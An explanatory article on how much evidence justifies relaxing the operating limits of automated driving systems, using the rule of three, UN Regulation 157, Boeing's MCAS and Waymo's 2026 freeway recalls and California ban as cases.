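Manufacturers usually intend restrictions to be temporary. A carmaker may launch a driving system limited to 60 km/h and plan to raise the limit to 130, or a robotaxi company may start on city streets and plan to add freeways. Developers and regulators disagree about what evidence justifies relaxing a limit. The dispute is hard to settle because a restricted system gathers nearly all its experience inside the limit, and even ten years of perfect driving at 60 km/h include no driving at 130.

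### What a clean record proves

If a system fails at an average rate of λ per mile, and the failures are independent, then:

P(no failures in n miles) = e^(−λn)

When λ is 3/n, this probability is e⁻³, or about 5%. A developer who has seen no failures in n miles can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death, and each death along the way raises the requirement:

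| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 million |

RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this arithmetic to automated cars. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph (40 km/h) would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods.

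Robotaxi fleets have since become large enough to accumulate test mileage much faster. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026, would cover 275 million miles in under four months at the pace RAND assumed. But robotaxis drive those miles among the public, after the decision to allow them there, which the evidence was supposed to inform.

Regulators require far fewer miles before deployment. Under California's 2026 rules, a manufacturer must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy it (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If no injury crash occurs in 50,000 miles, the upper bound on the injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's city benchmark. Because a test of this length can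 expose a bad system but not show that one is good, the decision rests mostly on the other safety criteria that the California DMV applies to permits.

### Why freeway miles need a separate count

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) calculates a network's failure probability as Burton does, by weighting each input by how often it occurs. Widening a limit changes these weights, so the failure probability can rise even if the network doesn't change. Suppose a robotaxi makes one harmful error per million miles in the city and ten per million on freeways. If freeways make up 2% of its driving, the average is a reassuring 1.2 errors per million miles. If the company then allows more freeway driving and the freeway share rises to 40%, the average becomes 4.6.

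The old average could not have revealed this. If a fleet has driven 300 million clean miles, but only 3 million of them on freeways, the data show with 95% confidence only that its freeway rate is below one per million miles. For deaths, that limit is a hundred times the target in the table. If human drivers have fewer deaths per mile on freeways than elsewhere, the freeway target is also stricter, and the fleet needs more freeway miles to show that it meets it.

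Experience in the city is still some evidence of how a car will perform on a freeway. Waymo launched its freeway service with the same software and sensors it uses on urban roads, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A network that has learned to recognise traffic cones in the city will probably recognise many of them on a freeway, but it has to do so from much farther away. On the stopping figures used earlier, a car at 105 km/h must recognise a row of cones 85 metres ahead to stop before it, compared with 16 metres at 40 km/h.

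Developers also learn less from freeway miles. Critical events are rarer on freeways, as Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann explains in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway (+ Important Note On Waymo’s Approach)* (2025), so developers have fewer chances to see how the system handles them. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calls freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

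### Simulation and less severe events

Developers can shorten the wait by counting events that happen more often than deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, for which the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Companies can detect trouble even earlier by counting entries into closed lanes, which they can do before anyone gets hurt.

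It is hard to estimate deaths from less severe events because the ratio between them varies. If one injury crash in 200 is fatal in the city but one in 50 is fatal on a freeway, a company that applies the city ratio to its freeway crashes will underestimate deaths by a factor of four. Automated cars may also have a different ratio from human drivers, because their crashes have different causes. Less severe events are therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for proving that deaths will be rare.

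Simulation can put a car through a rare situation many more times than road driving can. It shows how often the car fails in that situation, but data on how often the situation occurs have to come from real roads. If a car meets a closed freeway lane once in 5,000 miles and handles 30,000 simulated closures without an error, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 closures, or one in 50 million miles. The developer would have had to drive 150 million real miles for the same result.

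This holds only if the simulated closures contain whatever makes real ones difficult. Waymo's cars failed in May 2026 partly because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A simulation with cones and empty lanes would never have exposed this fault, however many times it ran. Developers can reduce the risk by replaying recorded closures and by checking that the simulator reproduces failures they have already seen on the road, but situations that nobody has recorded or imagined will still go untested.

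### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 cars, at first allowed automated lane keeping only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In June 2022 the UN's vehicle forum voted to raise the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permit automated lane changes. The amendment took effect in January 2023.

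The regulation requires better sensors for the higher speed. At 60 km/h, a car must detect what is ahead from at least 46 metres away. This minimum rises with the top speed the manufacturer declares, reaching 150 metres at 130 km/h. In bad weather the car must adapt, for instance by slowing down. A car that changes lanes must also monitor traffic approaching from behind.

Mercedes-Benz had started selling Drive Pilot in Germany only a month before the vote, so customers' experience at 60 km/h can hardly have influenced it. The regulators relied instead on engineering requirements, which each manufacturer still had to show that its own car met. This approach is defensible, because a clean record at 60 km/h would have been little evidence that a car could detect a stationary lorry at 150 metres. Its weakness is that a test of detection range does not measure how often the network will misjudge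 what it detects. In 2024 Mercedes-Benz raised its limit only to 95 km/h, which was less than the regulation allowed.

UNECE has also prepared a global regulation on automated driving systems, which relies less on fixed numbers. The manufacturer declares the ODD and justifies it with a safety case, supported by tests, an audit of its safety management, and monitoring of cars in service. On UNECE's timetable, a working party would settle the text in January 2026 and the parent forum would vote in June. A company that wants to widen an ODD would then need to show that its safety case covers the new conditions, rather than wait for a regulation to raise a numerical limit.

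### How Boeing widened a limit

MCAS, a conventional control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows the danger of widening a limit without revisiting the analysis behind it. It moved the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed and limited it to 0.6 degrees of tail movement. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time. The original version acted only when the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force were both high. The low-speed version needed only a high angle, measured by a single sensor.

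Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, and kept that rating for the stronger version. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration still listed the 0.6-degree limit. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor together with the other cockpit warnings it would set off, so the tests gave less support than they appeared to for the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

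In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, but MCAS could activate again after the pilots had countered it, so the total stabilizer movement was much larger and the crews could not easily correct it. Engineers had assessed MCAS as if its authority were small enough for a crew to correct easily. They made this mistake with a system that had no neural network, which would have made the analysis harder.

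### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo widened its limit on freeway driving in stages. In January 2024, it announced that its employees could take driverless rides on freeways around Phoenix, before it let in the public (Waymo, 2024). In November 2025, it opened freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles to a growing number of public passengers (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). It later added Miami and Austin.

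The first events Waymo lists in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until operational changes were in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

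Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate they made about 380,000 passes between 11 April and 18 May, so the 13 entries amount to about one per 29,000 passes. But the count does not separate freeways from city streets. If one pass in a hundred was on a freeway, the rate there was about one in 290. The entries also fell on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so 10,000 successful passes provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials would.

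Waymo filed a recall in June covering all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one. It resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, and every affected car had the update by 29 June. Public rides returned gradually from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Waymo said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that the service would include areas with construction.

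The fix did not prevent further incidents. The next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

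California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events in May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

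On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways and had no final remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished its update for this second recall on 6 November.

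Waymo says that none of the freeway closure events caused a collision or an injury, that they were "largely isolated incidents", and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It also restricted freeway driving in May without waiting for an order. These points are relevant, but the crash record comes from surface streets, and two dozen harmless entries into freeway closures do not show that the next one will be harmless. Even if one entry in 50 injured a worker, 24 entries would probably produce no injuries.

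### What a sound procedure needs

Boeing's mistake suggests that widening a limit first requires a new hazard analysis for the wider limit. For freeways, Waymo's engineers would have to reassess severity, because a car at 105 km/h carries nearly seven times as much energy as one at 40 km/h, and controllability, because a road worker has much less time to get out of the way. The safe response can also change, since stopping in a lane is more dangerous on a freeway than in the city. The analysis should also cover the fix. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so engineers also needed to know how often the cars would slow down unnecessarily in fast traffic.

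No analysis is complete, so the developer should add exposure gradually. The rule of three suggests how gradually. After n clean miles, the rate may still be as high as 3/n, so m further miles could bring up to 3m/n failures. A developer who will accept at most one expected failure in the next stage can therefore drive:

m = n / 3

Each stage without a failure increases the total mileage by a third, so going from 3 million miles to 300 million takes about 16 stages. Doubling the total at each stage would take only seven, but would allow up to three expected failures per stage. Even one death is far too many, so the early stages need safety drivers, lower speeds or strong evidence from simulation. Waymo's employee-only rides limited exposure, but they did not make a construction zone any safer for the people working in it.

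Developers also need to set the criteria before they see the results. Suppose a company tests ten software versions, all exactly as dangerous as the limit allows, and runs each for 3/λ miles. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance that at least one version has a clean record is 40%. If the company launches that version and cites its record, the stated 95% confidence means little. Regulators can prevent this by agreeing in advance on the distance, the events that count as failures and the number of attempts.

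Restoring a limit should require less evidence than widening it. If the target is no more than one wrong entry per 10,000 closures, a fleet needs 30,000 closures without a wrong entry to show that it has met the target. But if it has wrong entries at two separate closures in the first 1,000, it is almost certainly not meeting the target, because a fleet that met it would do this badly only about once in 200 times. A company that waits for an injury before restoring the limit ignores this early warning.

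A company must also be able to restore the limit quickly in practice. Waymo owns its cars and can take them all off freeways within a day, as it did in May. It was slower in November, when its cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the incident near Burlingame. California acted two days after that. Restoring a limit is harder for a carmaker whose customers own the cars, because some may not install an update and others may object to losing a function they paid for. The carmaker should decide how to handle both problems before it widens the limit.

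Restoring a limit has drawbacks, which those deciding on it should weigh. Robotaxi passengers in California now face longer trips on surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. If Waymo's cars were otherwise very safe on freeways, banning them only from construction zones would have fewer drawbacks. But such a ban works only if the cars can recognise a closure or know about it beforehand, and Waymo had already tried to improve both abilities in June.

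### Who has to prove it

In California, the developer must justify lifting a restriction. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (ODD). The restriction stays if the DMV finds that deficiencies remain. The DMV has not given a date for its decision.

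By contrast, American federal rules mostly let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts when it has evidence of a defect. Claims Journal reports that the agency is now examining whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Under this approach a developer can widen its limits quickly, but the public bears the risk while investigators collect the evidence. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UNECE's global regulation has one version for countries that approve vehicles in advance and another for those that rely on self-certification.

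Developers can reasonably object to strict proof in advance. Nobody can drive 300 million freeway miles without using freeways, and a regulator who demands statistical proof for every new condition would keep even a very safe system off the road indefinitely. Regulators can instead accept weaker evidence for a small, reversible step and ask for more before each larger one. Once a developer's own fix has failed, as Waymo's did, regulators can reasonably expect direct evidence on the hazard it was meant to address, instead of another general comparison with human drivers.

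Waymo could gather this evidence for closed lanes. If its test cars pass 100 freeway closures a day with specialists at the wheel, 30 days without entering a closed lane would show an entry rate below one in 1,000 closures, and 300 days would show a rate below one in 10,000. Waymo would have to count every entry that a specialist prevented, and vary the closures enough for the trials to be nearly independent. The regulator would have to say which rate it requires before testing begins.
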